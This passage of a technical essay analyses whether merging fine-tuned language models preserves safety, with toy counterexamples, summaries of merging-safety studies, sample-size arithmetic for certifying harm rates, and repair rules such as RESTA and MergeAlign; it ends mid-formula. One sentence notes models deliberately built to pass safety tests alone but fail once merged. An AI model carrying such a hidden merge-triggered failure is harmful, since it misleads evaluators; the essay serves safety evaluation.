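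Random choice between components has the same property by the definition of an average, but for soups it is an assumption that has to be tested. Rame and colleagues call it a working hypothesis and acknowledge that the theory behind it is incomplete. They also suggest that "carefully inspected rewards" could set the bounds within which users personalise their models. That works only if we can learn something about the soups by inspecting the components they lie between.

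Even where the inequality holds, it constrains only the average cost, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If every response from either component has a cost of −0.6, a soup satisfies the inequality even when one response in ten is harmful, with a cost of +3, as long as the others have a cost of −1.

A soup that matches its components' average harm rate can also be less safe than they are on a single prompt. If each component has a 1% chance of harm on each of 100 prompts, a soup that always responds harmfully to one of them and never to the other 99 has the same average.

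Small tests can also miss an increase in rare harms. If the component models cause some severe harm once in 100,000 responses and the averaged model causes it once in 10,000, the risk has risen tenfold, but a test of 2,000 responses would probably not catch a single case.

A further problem is that the inequality may hold for the rewards in training and fail for harm. Suppose two components were trained on their own reward minus the cost, with these average scores:

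| | Brevity | Friendliness | Cost | Brevity minus cost | Friendliness minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Friendliness model | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal soup | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Linear mode connectivity holds for both training rewards, since 1.3 is more than the average of 2 and 0. It fails for cost, which rises from 0 to 0.5, and a developer who checked only the training rewards would miss this increase. To show that the soup stays within a harm budget that its component models meet, the developer has to check the inequality for the cost itself.

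The inequality doesn't cover negative coefficients either. Shi and colleagues used them to merge a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for harmlessness, then asked how to burn down a house. With weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the soup listed accelerants. With weights of 3 and −2, or more extreme ones, it repeated a single word. A service that lets users set their own weights therefore has to keep each weight between zero and one.

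### What the proof assumes

Rame and colleagues prove that soups are close to optimal in a simplified setting. They treat each reward as a quadratic function of the weights with a single peak, and assume that each component has reached the peak of its own reward. In the simplest version, the reward falls equally fast in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

Here ‖θ − θᵢ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights and ηᵢ is how sharply the reward curves. For a user with preference weights w₁ and w₂, setting the derivative of the weighted reward to zero gives the best possible model:

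θ = (w₁η₁θ₁ + w₂η₂θ₂) / (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂).

This optimum is a weighted average of the tuned models' weights, so merging can reach it exactly. However, the averaging coefficients are proportional to wᵢηᵢ rather than to the preference weights wᵢ. If the first reward curves four times as sharply as the second, a user who cares equally about both needs coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2.

In the more realistic version, a reward may curve sharply in one weight and gently in another. The best coefficient then differs from weight to weight, but a soup uses one coefficient for the whole network. Rame and colleagues bound the reward this loses in terms of M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any single weight. Suppose each component scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. For a user who cares equally about both, the best soup scores 0.75, while the best possible model scores at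 most 0.78 if M is 2 and at most 0.92 if M is 10.

A quadratic function with a peak lies above the straight line between any two of its points, so linear mode connectivity follows here. If harmlessness had the same shape, the averaged model would meet the harmlessness budget whenever the original models did. A quadratic approximates any smooth function well over a short enough distance, so the proof needs the weights to stay close.

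But harmlessness may not have a peak nearby. Each component was trained to maximise its own reward, so it is reasonable to expect that reward to curve downwards around it. If no component was trained to maximise harmlessness, the quadratic approximation of harmlessness over a short distance could just as well curve upwards. The proof also bounds the loss in the user's combined reward, not the rise in harm.

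### Two safe ends and a harmful middle

A model with a single adjustable weight θ shows how harm can rise in the middle. Suppose someone asks for instructions to make a toxic gas, and the model can give one of three answers. It assigns each answer a logit, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability by exponentiating and rescaling:

| Answer | Logit |
|---|---|
| Curt refusal | −6θ |
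| Warm refusal | 6θ |
| The instructions | 2 |

The reference model has θ = 0. Training for brevity moved θ to −1, where the model almost always refuses curtly. Training for friendliness moved it to +1, where the model almost always refuses warmly. Each component gives out the instructions 1.8% of the time, so both meet a limit of 2%. A soup's θ is the weighted average of −1 and +1:

| Coefficient on the friendly model | θ | Chance of giving the instructions |
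|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 79% |

Both components learned to refuse, but by moving the same weight in opposite directions. Averaging cancels the two changes and restores the unsafe reference model. If the components had been linearly mode connected, every soup would have stayed at or below 1.8%.

When two models are a distance D apart, the harm on the line between them can exceed the straight-line average by at most L × D²/8, where L is the harm curve's largest downward curvature along that line. Halving the distance divides this limit by four. Here L is about 6 and D is 2, so the limit is 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the two settings of θ were 0.2 apart, the excess could be at most three percentage points. A developer who knew the curvature could use this limit as a guarantee, but nobody can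 measure the curvature of harm everywhere between two networks with billions of weights.

### Merging has no general optimality guarantee

Soups rely on the assumption that, for any preference weights, some soup is the ideal model for the weighted reward. Shi and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail when training uses the KL divergence to keep models near the reference model, and also with most of the similar penalties that developers use instead.

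Their counterexample is a tiny network that chooses between three responses. A constant input feeds three hidden units, each connected to the logits of all three responses. The reference model gives the responses equal probability. There are three rewards, and reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others. In component i, the weights from the input to hidden unit i and from that unit to response i are 1, and all other weights are 0. At β = 1, component i is exactly the ideal model for reward i.

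Merging averages both layers, so the connections into and out of hidden unit i both become the merging coefficient aᵢ, and the logit of response i is their product, aᵢ². For a user with preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal model's logits must differ by the same amounts as the weighted rewards, so they must be t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some number t. The merging coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits. Since t cannot be negative, the roots sum to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39, but merging coefficients must sum to 1, so no soup can match the ideal model.

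Using the preference weights as averaging coefficients gives probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, while the ideal is 23%, 32% and 45%. Logit mixing gives the ideal exactly. Shi and colleagues add that even when some averaged model is ideal, its coefficients can be complicated to find, so using the preference weights instead may give a worse model.

The loss in this example is small and unrelated to harm, but the same mechanism can weaken a harmlessness penalty. Suppose a model chooses between a harmless answer with a logit of 0 and a harmful one. Two components each give the harmful answer a logit of −4, which makes its probability 1.8%. The first uses hidden unit 1, with a weight of 1 going in and −4 coming out, and the second uses hidden unit 2 with the same weights. An equal soup averages the components, so each unit has a weight of ½ going in and −2 coming out, and contributes −1. The harmful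 answer's logit is then −2, and its probability rises to 12%. With four such components, each using its own unit, the probability would be 27%.

Log-averaging would keep the logit at −4, because it preserves a penalty that all components share. A soup keeps the full penalty only if the components implement it in the same part of the network. If both had used hidden unit 1, the averaged weights would be 1 and −4, and the logit would stay at −4. This is a good reason to tune components from a shared reference model, especially one that already refuses harmful requests, because the components then inherit the same safety mechanism and have less need to learn their own.

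Low-rank adapters raise a similar issue because each one changes the weights by the product of two small matrices. Averaging each matrix across adapters and then multiplying the results isn't the same as averaging the products, which is what averaging the models' weights requires.

Shi and colleagues also show that two models can behave identically and still merge differently. An attention layer, which controls how much each token draws on the others, multiplies two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Flipping the sign of both sets leaves every product unchanged, so the model's outputs stay the same. But averaging a weight of 2 with its flipped copy, −2, gives 0. The researchers tested this on two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factual accuracy. With normally trained models, soups did about as well as logit mixing. When the researchers flipped the signs in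 the last two layers of one model, the soups fell noticeably behind.

Fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to flip signs like this, but the example shows that no guarantee about a soup can rest on its components' behaviour alone. Safety test results depend only on a model's outputs, so the flipped and unflipped versions would get the same result, even though one might make a safe soup and the other might not.

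The theorem and these examples show that some networks merge badly, so any claim about a soup's safety needs either further assumptions about the weights or a test of the soup itself. They do not show that trained language models usually merge badly.

### When only the last layer differs

In one case, the soup's behaviour does follow from the components' outputs. Most language models end with a linear layer, which multiplies the network's internal summary h of the text so far by a matrix W to get the logits of the next token. Shi and colleagues point out that if the components differ only in this matrix, merging them is the same as logit mixing:

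(a₁W₁ + a₂W₂)h = a₁(W₁h) + a₂(W₂h).

The left side is the soup's logits, and the right side is the average of the components' logits. With equal coefficients, this means that the earlier example, in which log-averaging raised harm from 9% to 32%, applies to soups as well. If A, B and H are single-token answers, the following logits reproduce the components' probabilities:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equal soup |
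|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | −0.11 | −4.61 | −2.36 |
| B (harmless) | −4.61 | −0.11 | −2.36 |
| H (harmful) | −2.41 | −2.41 | −2.41 |

In the averaged model, or "soup", H is almost level with the other two answers. Linear mode connectivity fails here, because each component model is harmless 91% of the time and the soup only 68% of the time. The toxic-gas example shows the same failure, since its logits are also linear in the weight being averaged.

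For longer answers, such a soup mixes logits token by token, so it can also write an opening that is rare for one component and continue it badly. The bound based on the overlap of whole responses doesn't cover this case.

Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, so averaging weights is only approximately equivalent to averaging predictions. Rame and colleagues show that a soup's predictions approximate the average of its components' predictions, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the components' weights. On captioning, averaging the predictions scored higher than the soup but took twice as much computation to run.

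This approximation can't show whether a soup is safe. Unlike averaging probabilities, averaging logits can raise harm at a given token above the components' average. For nearby models, however, the gap between the two methods shrinks with the square of the distance between the models, as does the error that the approximation ignores, so the extra harm is about the same size as that error.

### Harm scores along the interpolation

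Rame and colleagues didn't score harm separately in their language experiments. Their assistant task used prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, but all four reward models scored answers for adequacy. In the appendix, they check the quality of soups of the two summary models by measuring how predictable the text is to other language models and how a news-quality classifier rates it, neither of which concerns safety.

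Rame and colleagues did include one safety-related reward in a test with images. A detector estimated how likely an image was to be safe by comparing it with a list of unsafe words, and they combined this reward with two for visual appeal. The soup scored lower than a model retrained on all three rewards, although soups had done better than retraining with the two visual rewards alone. Rame and colleagues suspect that safety was too different from the other two, since lower-quality images were less likely to be flagged as unsafe. Conflicting rewards push the components further apart, which weakens both linear mode connectivity and the bound. They propose training one model on all the rewards first and tuning the separate components from there.

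Jang and colleagues' main tests cover personal preferences and general helpfulness, but not harm. The merged models were about as helpful as the unchanged Tulu-7B, and ordinary RLHF was the most helpful. The appendices break down the win rates by preference and combination.

Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tuned Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, merged the three models with ten sets of weights, and scored the answers on 2,000 test prompts with a harmlessness reward model, where higher is better. The harmless model scored 1.62, the humorous one 0.45 and the helpful one −1.15. Linear mode connectivity predicts that each soup should score at least the weighted average of these three numbers:

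| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Weighted average of components | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| ⅓ each | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.55 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.71 | −0.92 |

Seven of the ten soups scored below the weighted average for harmlessness, including four of the six shown here. Most of the same soups were more helpful than their weighted average. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, the soup scored 1.34 for helpfulness, against an average of 0.96. The helpful model seems to have influenced the soups more than its weight would suggest, at the expense of harmlessness. Some of the gaps are small and the scores come without margins of error, so the exact count means less than the overall pattern.

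None of the soups scored below the worst component, so the weaker conclusion held even though the inequality failed. But these components' harmlessness scores were very far apart, so a soup could fall well short of the average and still beat the worst component. Under a common constraint, the average and the worst score may be almost the same. If all three components had only just met the same limit, a shortfall of 0.27, the largest in this experiment, would have meant that the soup violated that limit. Components trained under the same constraint might also stay closer together and lose less when merged, but this experiment didn't test that.

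## Safety measured in merged models

Some of the harm in Shi and colleagues' soups may have come from the helpful model. A developer who has checked every component faces a different risk, that merging creates harmful behaviour none of the components had. Most published measurements come from pools with at least one unsafe model, so they are weak evidence about pools in which every model is safe.

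### Merging with an unsafe model

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) measured safety in merges of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails30K, a public test set, and labelled the answers with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. The safe-answer rate is the share of answers it labelled safe.

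Their first two pools each paired a general assistant with a subject specialist. One pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH-2 (science and mathematics), and the other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM (biology). They merged each pair in four ways:

- TIES adds the specialist's changes to the assistant's weights but leaves out the smallest ones. With several specialists, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction for each weight.
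- DARE-TIES also drops some of the changes at random.
- SLERP moves along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line.
- LM-Cocktail averages the weights and favours models that do better on sample questions.

The first three rules have settings, such as the weight given to the specialist model. Hammoud and colleagues chose these settings in two ways, neither of which took safety into account. They tried a fixed grid of settings and kept the merge with the best subject accuracy. They also ran an evolutionary search, which scores a batch of settings on subject questions and then tries new ones close to the best.

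| Safe-answer rate | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Components alone | 91.5% and 64.8% | 97.9% and 48.3% |
| TIES, grid | 72.7% | 89.3% |
| TIES, evolutionary search | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| DARE-TIES, grid | 72.9% | 89.3% |
| DARE-TIES, evolutionary search | 60.6% | 80.1% |
| SLERP, grid | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| SLERP, evolutionary search | 71.9% | 86.0% |
| LM-Cocktail | 72.5% | 92.6% |

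The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral pair better than the Llama pair. Every Mistral merge scored below the average of its two components' scores, and two scored below MAmmoTH itself. Every Llama merge scored above the average, although OpenBioLLM was the least safe model in the study.

The results were worse with three models. Hammoud and colleagues added WizardMath, a mathematics model with a safe-answer rate of 80.0%, to the Mistral pair. When they used evolutionary search to optimise for subject accuracy, the merged models had safe-answer rates of 49.1% (TIES) and 48.3% (DARE-TIES), below the 65.0% of the least safe component. LM-Cocktail scored 62.3%.

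They also tested someone else's published merge, which had more than 3,000 downloads. It combined seven Mistral-based models using DARE. Three of the seven had safe-answer rates above 90%, and the lowest rate was 61.8%, but the merge had a rate of 53.0%.

Every pool in this study included a model that gave unsafe answers to at least 35% of the prompts, so the study does not show that merging safe models can produce a harmful one, although at least one later paper cites it as evidence of that. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly describes the finding as misalignment passing from the base model to the merge. In the pools of two and three, the base models were the safest components.

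Misalignment does spread from the component models, as the abstract by Hammoud and colleagues says, but inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because six of their merges were less safe than every component. Three of the six were within five points of the worst component, and chance may account for some of that gap. The other three were 9 to 17 points below the worst component, far more than sampling error on 1,733 prompts would produce. Merging can therefore add harm when at least one component is already unsafe. The study leaves open whether it can do so when all the components are safe.

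### Including safety in the search

Some of the added harm came from choosing settings by subject accuracy alone. Hammoud and colleagues therefore treat safety as another skill that the search has to preserve. They have an uncensored model write harmful questions and every component model answer them. Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals, and one of these, chosen at random, becomes the target answer. If no component refuses a question, they discard it. Each specialist also writes and answers questions in its own subject. Using 1,000 questions of each kind, they search for the settings that make the merged model best reproduce both sets of answers, with the subject questions weighted at 0.3.

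With DARE-TIES, this raised the safe-answer rate of the Llama merge from 80.1% to 96.1% and left biology accuracy at 73.8%. The safe-answer rate rose from 60.6% to 78.3% for the merged Mistral pair, whose science accuracy also rose slightly, and from 48.3% to 81.1% for the three-model merge. None of these merges was as safe as its safest component, and the two Mistral-based merges still answered about a fifth of the prompts unsafely.

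Safety also depends on how the two goals are weighted. When subject questions counted as much as safety questions, the safe-answer rate of the Llama merge under TIES dropped from 96.0% to 88.9%, with no gain in accuracy. The remedy treats safety as a score that developers trade against other scores, and it sets no limit on harm.

It also depends on at least one component refusing. Because questions that no component refuses are discarded, the search misses the harms that all the components share, which are the ones log-averaging can amplify. Hammoud and colleagues warn that users may wrongly believe the resulting models are perfectly safe, and they recommend checking every component before merging. AlignMerge, MergeAlign and *SafeMERGE* (2025) instead build safety into the merging rule.

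### Merging a safety model with a general one

Aakanksha and colleagues asked whether a developer should train one model on a mixture of safety and general data or train two models and merge them. They started from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model not optimised for safety, and trained versions on 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. They trained each version once with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They then merged the 0% and 100% versions.

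The test prompts, in six languages, were written to provoke harmful answers, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The figures show how much each model reduced the number of harmful answers compared with Aya 23, so higher is safer:

| Model | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 41.4% | 39.2% |
| Only safety data | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| One model, 15% safety data | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| Merge, linear average | 49.1% | 48.6% |
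| Merge, SLERP | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Merge, TIES | 45.2% | 65.1% |
| Merge, DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 55.9% |

All eight of Aakanksha and colleagues' merges were between their two components in safety, unlike the worst of Hammoud and colleagues' merges. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing the data. On safety, that holds for three of the four merges with DPO but only one of the four with supervised fine-tuning. TIES was the least safe merge with one training method and the safest with the other.

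Aakanksha and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment with linear averaging, the merge beat the 15% model on safety even when the safety model had a weight of only 0.3. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the linear merges trail the 15% model by about six points or more.

The six-language averages hide large differences between languages. For Spanish, with supervised fine-tuning, the two components reduced harmful answers by 32% and 71%, but their TIES merge reduced them by only 33%, losing almost all of the safer component's advantage. For Hindi, the components reduced harmful answers by 47% and 51%, and the SLERP merge reduced them by 65%, making it safer than either component.

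Applying DPO to each component and then merging with SLERP reduced harmful answers by 57.8%. Merging first and then applying DPO reduced them by 61.2%, though general quality improved less. Training after the merge can correct problems that merging causes, but every mixture then needs its own training run.

### Five specialists and nine merging rules

In a larger comparison, *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tuned five specialists from each of eight starting models, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, then merged all five. The safety score draws on four test sets. Three measure how often a model refuses harmful prompts, and the fourth, XSTest, is designed to catch models that refuse too much. The combined score, where higher is better, is therefore not exactly a harm rate.

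| Starting model | Equal average | Lowest of nine rules | Highest of nine rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.4% | 38.4% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 81.3% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2% | 35.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 84.6% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.6% | 68.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 68.2% | 62.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 55.4% | 79.3% |
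| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 81.4% | 79.6% | 91.8% |

No merging rule was reliably the safest. TIES scored lowest of the nine on Gemma 2 2B and highest on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. The starting model made a more consistent difference. Equal averaging had a mean score of 79% when the starting model was already instruction-tuned and 58% when it was not, although Gemma 2 9B was an exception. He et al. suggest that instruction tuning keeps the specialists closer together because they share more of their training.

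These safety tables list only merged models, so they can't show how much safety each merge lost compared with its components. Since only one specialist in five had safety training, the experiment mostly measures how well a merge spreads one component's safety to the rest.

### Merges in which every component had safety training

Ines's service would tune every component under the same harm budget before merging. The experiment closest to this in Aakanksha and colleagues' study used six models, each fine-tuned in one language with the same 15% share of safety data. The TIES merge of all six reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more than a single model trained on all the languages together. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models reduced harm by about two more points. These results compare merging with joint training rather than with the six separate models, so we can't tell from them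 whether merging reduced safety.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a more direct check on five task-specific versions of Llama 2, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and all ten pairwise merges of them. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the merges complied in 0.0% of cases on average, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. This is encouraging for merges of models with a shared safe origin. But the requests made no attempt to get around the model's training, and the paper does not give compliance rates for the five unmerged versions.

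Other recent work studies adapters, which a personalised service would be more likely to store for each user than whole models. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) merges a user's adapter with a separate safety adapter. It reports that some standard merging rules gave slightly lower harm scores than its own rule but reduced accuracy on the user's task by more. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging safety adapters with capability adapters can dilute safety, and advises developers to report the worst case as well as the average.

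Sound adapters can also interfere with each other. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that a simple merge of four adapters that had passed an audit cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 60.3%. When one of the four was defective, the loss roughly doubled, to 21.7 points. The test measured mathematical skill, but refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour, so interference could plausibly weaken it too.

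In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) state that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of their components had, but they give no measurements. People can also deliberately build models that pass safety tests alone and fail them once merged. None of these experiments demonstrates or rules out unsafe behaviour emerging when ordinary components that are each safe are merged. They also don't measure harm before and after merging in the case closest to Ines's service, where developers tune components to different preferences under one harm budget.

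### How a merge keeps, loses or gains safety

Each component's weights are the reference model's weights plus the changes made in tuning, so an average contains the whole reference model plus a fraction of each component's changes. If the reference model already refuses harmful requests and tuning leaves that behaviour alone, the merge should keep it at full strength. If only one component learned to refuse, the merge receives only a fraction of the changes that taught it to do so.

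Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse a harmful request or comply, and safety tuning lowers the logit for complying by 4. The safety component then complies 1.8% of the time. If the other four components don't change this logit and it depends linearly on the weights, an equal average of the five lowers it by only 0.8, and the merged model complies 31% of the time. If the reference model had started with the logit 4 lower, all five components and their average would comply 1.8% of the time. This fits He and colleagues' higher scores for merges that started from instruction-tuned models, although they didn't test the explanation.

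Tuning for an unrelated skill can also weaken a model's refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for reasoning and for medical assistance. Harmful answers increased in all 11 categories of the HEx-PHI safety test. Merging the tuned models with their originals then reduced harmful answers in most categories, and often improved task performance. Merging can therefore make a tuned model safer by moving it back towards a safer one.

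Merging rules that discard changes can have larger effects on safety, for better or worse. When components change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps only the changes in the stronger direction, so it may discard the safety component's change or keep it and discard the changes that oppose it. This may partly explain why TIES did so well in some experiments and so badly in others.

A merge can be safer than all its components if each has a different harmful behaviour. Averaging can weaken these behaviours just as it weakened the harmlessness penalty in the earlier example with hidden units. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful answer a logit of −4 and a harmless one a logit of 0. Each of two components raises the harmful logit by 4 through its own hidden unit, with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 4, so each gives the harmful answer half the time. An equal soup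 halves both weights, so each unit contributes ½ × 2 = 1. The harmful logit is then −2, and the soup gives the harmful answer 12% of the time. The Hindi result may have a similar cause, but nobody has checked.

Rounding can also make a model less safe. Developers often test an adapter running alongside the original model, then add it to the model's weights to save computation. The two versions should behave identically, but computers round the weights when storing them, which can change the model's answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared the two versions of 51 trained models, using 3,406 prompts that tested whether misleading cues sway a model. The versions agreed on 92.4% to 99.1% of prompts, and only three models met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which included 99% agreement. Merging weakened the effect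 of one training method, probably because its small changes were spread over many weights and were partly lost in rounding. If 1% of answers change, a test of the unmerged version can't show that the merged version's harm rate is below 0.1%.

### What a test of the components certifies

A developer can apply test results from component models to a merge by assuming linear mode connectivity for harm. Song and Zheng define this property more loosely than Rame and colleagues do, requiring only that no model on the line between two others be worse than the worse one by more than a small tolerance. If this held for harm, a limit on average harm that both models met would also hold for their merges, to within the tolerance. Without such an assumption, the developer has to test the merges.

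Suppose that a developer draws n prompts at random, samples one answer to each, and finds no harmful answers. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance has to be at most 5%, so n must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.1%, that is about 3,000 trials. A single harmful answer raises the requirement to about 4,740. Even if every answer were safe, the 1,733 prompts that Hammoud and colleagues used could only show a rate below 0.17%.

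Suppose the service offers eight combinations, as Jang and colleagues' three pairs of opposing preferences did, and the developer wants all eight to be below 0.1%. With 3,000 trials each, every test has up to a 5% chance of passing a combination that is over the limit, so the chance of at least one such mistake could reach 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each test can have at most a 0.625% chance of this mistake, which takes about 5,075 clean trials per combination, or about 40,600 in total.

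The number of trials per combination grows slowly, but the number of combinations doubles with every new pair of preferences. Ten pairs need only 20 components but allow 1,024 combinations. Each combination would need about 9,900 clean trials, or about 10 million in total. Retuning one component changes half of the combinations, so the developer would have to retest 512.

Running only 3,000 trials, with a combination picked at random for each, certifies the average harm rate across users rather than the rate for each user. If one of the 1,024 combinations always gave harmful answers and the others never did, the average would be just under 0.1%. The service would be within its limit even though one group of users received only harmful answers.

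Testing on random prompts likewise gives a guarantee only about the average across prompts. A guarantee for each prompt would take about 3,000 samples per prompt. Repeated samples add no information if the model always picks its most likely next token, as the models did in Hammoud and colleagues' tests, because it gives the same answer every time.

Preference weights can usually take any value between zero and one, so no finite test covers them all, and the developer has to assume something about the untested values. One option is to assume that the harm rate changes by at most K per unit change in the weight. If the tested mixtures of two components are spaced s apart, every mixture is within s/2 of a tested one, so its harm rate exceeds the bound for the tested mixtures by at most K × s/2.

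Suppose every tested mixture has a certified harm rate below 0.1% and the developer wants the rest to stay below 0.2%. If the harm rate can change by at most one percentage point over the whole range of coefficients, K is 0.01 and six evenly spaced mixtures are enough. In the earlier toxic-gas example, harm rose from 27% to 79% as the coefficient moved from 0.75 to 0.5, so K is at least 2 and the developer would need at least 1,001 mixtures. The number of possible mixtures also grows with the number of components. With coefficients in steps of 0.1, there are 11 mixtures of two components, 66 of three and 3,003 of six.

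A test can show that K is too small if harm rises faster between two tested mixtures than K allows, but it can't prove that K is large enough, because a narrow spike in harm could lie between any two tested points. A service can avoid relying on K by offering a fixed menu of mixtures and testing each one. Ines could then choose among perhaps a dozen settings for brevity and friendliness, but she could not set the balance freely.

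## Merging rules designed to keep safety

Testing every mixture takes a lot of time and computing, so a merging rule that kept them all safe would be useful. Researchers have proposed several rules meant to preserve safety, mostly to repair models that became less safe after tuning for a skill such as mathematics or medicine. All of them work with each component's update, which is its weights minus those of the model it started from.

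### Adding a safety update

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, which finds a safety direction by first training a model to be harmful. The developer tunes a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers and calls the resulting update h. If moving along h makes a model more harmful, moving the other way should make it safer, so the rule subtracts a fraction of h from the model that needs repair:

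repaired weights = θ − αh.

Djuhera and colleagues, who developed *SafeMERGE*, replicated RESTA with substitute harmful data because the original data was unavailable. In their worst case, tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.0%, but also raised the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, from 14.2% to 22.1%. RESTA cut harmful answers to 18.3%, but accuracy fell to 56.3%, erasing almost all the gain from tuning.

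MergeAlign adds a safety update instead of subtracting a harmful one. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, start with three models: a pre-trained base θ, an expert θ_d tuned from it for one subject, and a general assistant θ_a tuned from it to be helpful and safe. The rule adds both updates in full:

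merged weights = θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ).

They tested this on Llama 3 8B experts in medicine and finance, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the assistant. Safety classifiers judged answers to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails and 659 red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. The last column is the average score on tests of the subject.

| Model | Safe, BeaverTails | Safe, red-team | Subject score |
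|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine expert | 67.8% | 29.7% | 61.4 |
| Medicine expert, merged | 99.7% | 98.3% | 61.3 |
| Finance expert | 79.7% | 53.0% | 74.5 |
| Finance expert, merged | 99.7% | 97.9% | 74.1 |
| Assistant alone | 99.3% | 98.8% | 58.1 (medicine), 70.8 (finance) |

The merged models were about as safe as the assistant and lost almost none of their expertise. Training the medicine expert further on human preference data did worse, reaching 89.6% on BeaverTails even when all the weights were adjusted.

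Adding updates in full probably explains some of this. In the earlier example of five averaged components, safety tuning lowered the logit for complying with a harmful request by 4, and averaging cut this reduction to 0.8. Adding the whole safety update would keep it at 4. In the 2024 version of the paper, Thakkar and colleagues report that weights below 1 on the two updates worked less well. They also tried SLERP between the medicine expert and the assistant. The safety score was 88.5% with a weight of 0.7 on the assistant and 79.4% with 0.7 on the expert.

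On Qwen 2.5 models, MergeAlign made a coding expert safer with little loss of skill, but it made a mathematics expert both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. They also note that their Llama assistant was almost perfectly safe on these tests, so the results may not hold with a less safe one.

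### Mixing the aligned model back in

The rule in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, by Farn and colleagues, needs only the aligned model a developer started from and the tuned version:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned model + λ × tuned model.

At λ = 1 the tuned model is unchanged, at λ = 0 the developer gets the aligned model back, and any value in between keeps a fraction λ of the update. Farn and colleagues chose λ by validation performance on the tuned task and averaged results over three training runs. They also plotted harmful answers on AdvBench against task performance for a range of λ. The curves were smooth, and the best merges often came close to the aligned model's safety while matching or beating the tuned model at its task.

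The merge also restored most of the ability to follow detailed instructions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had lost in tuning. Farn and colleagues found that merging reduced the loss of safety in models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

### Changing only the layers that drift

SafeMERGE changes only those layers of a tuned model that fail a test. For each layer, the developer subtracts an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's to get V, the change that alignment training made there. The test compares the tuned layer's update U with the part of U that lies along directions used by V:

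ρ = cos(U, CU), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.

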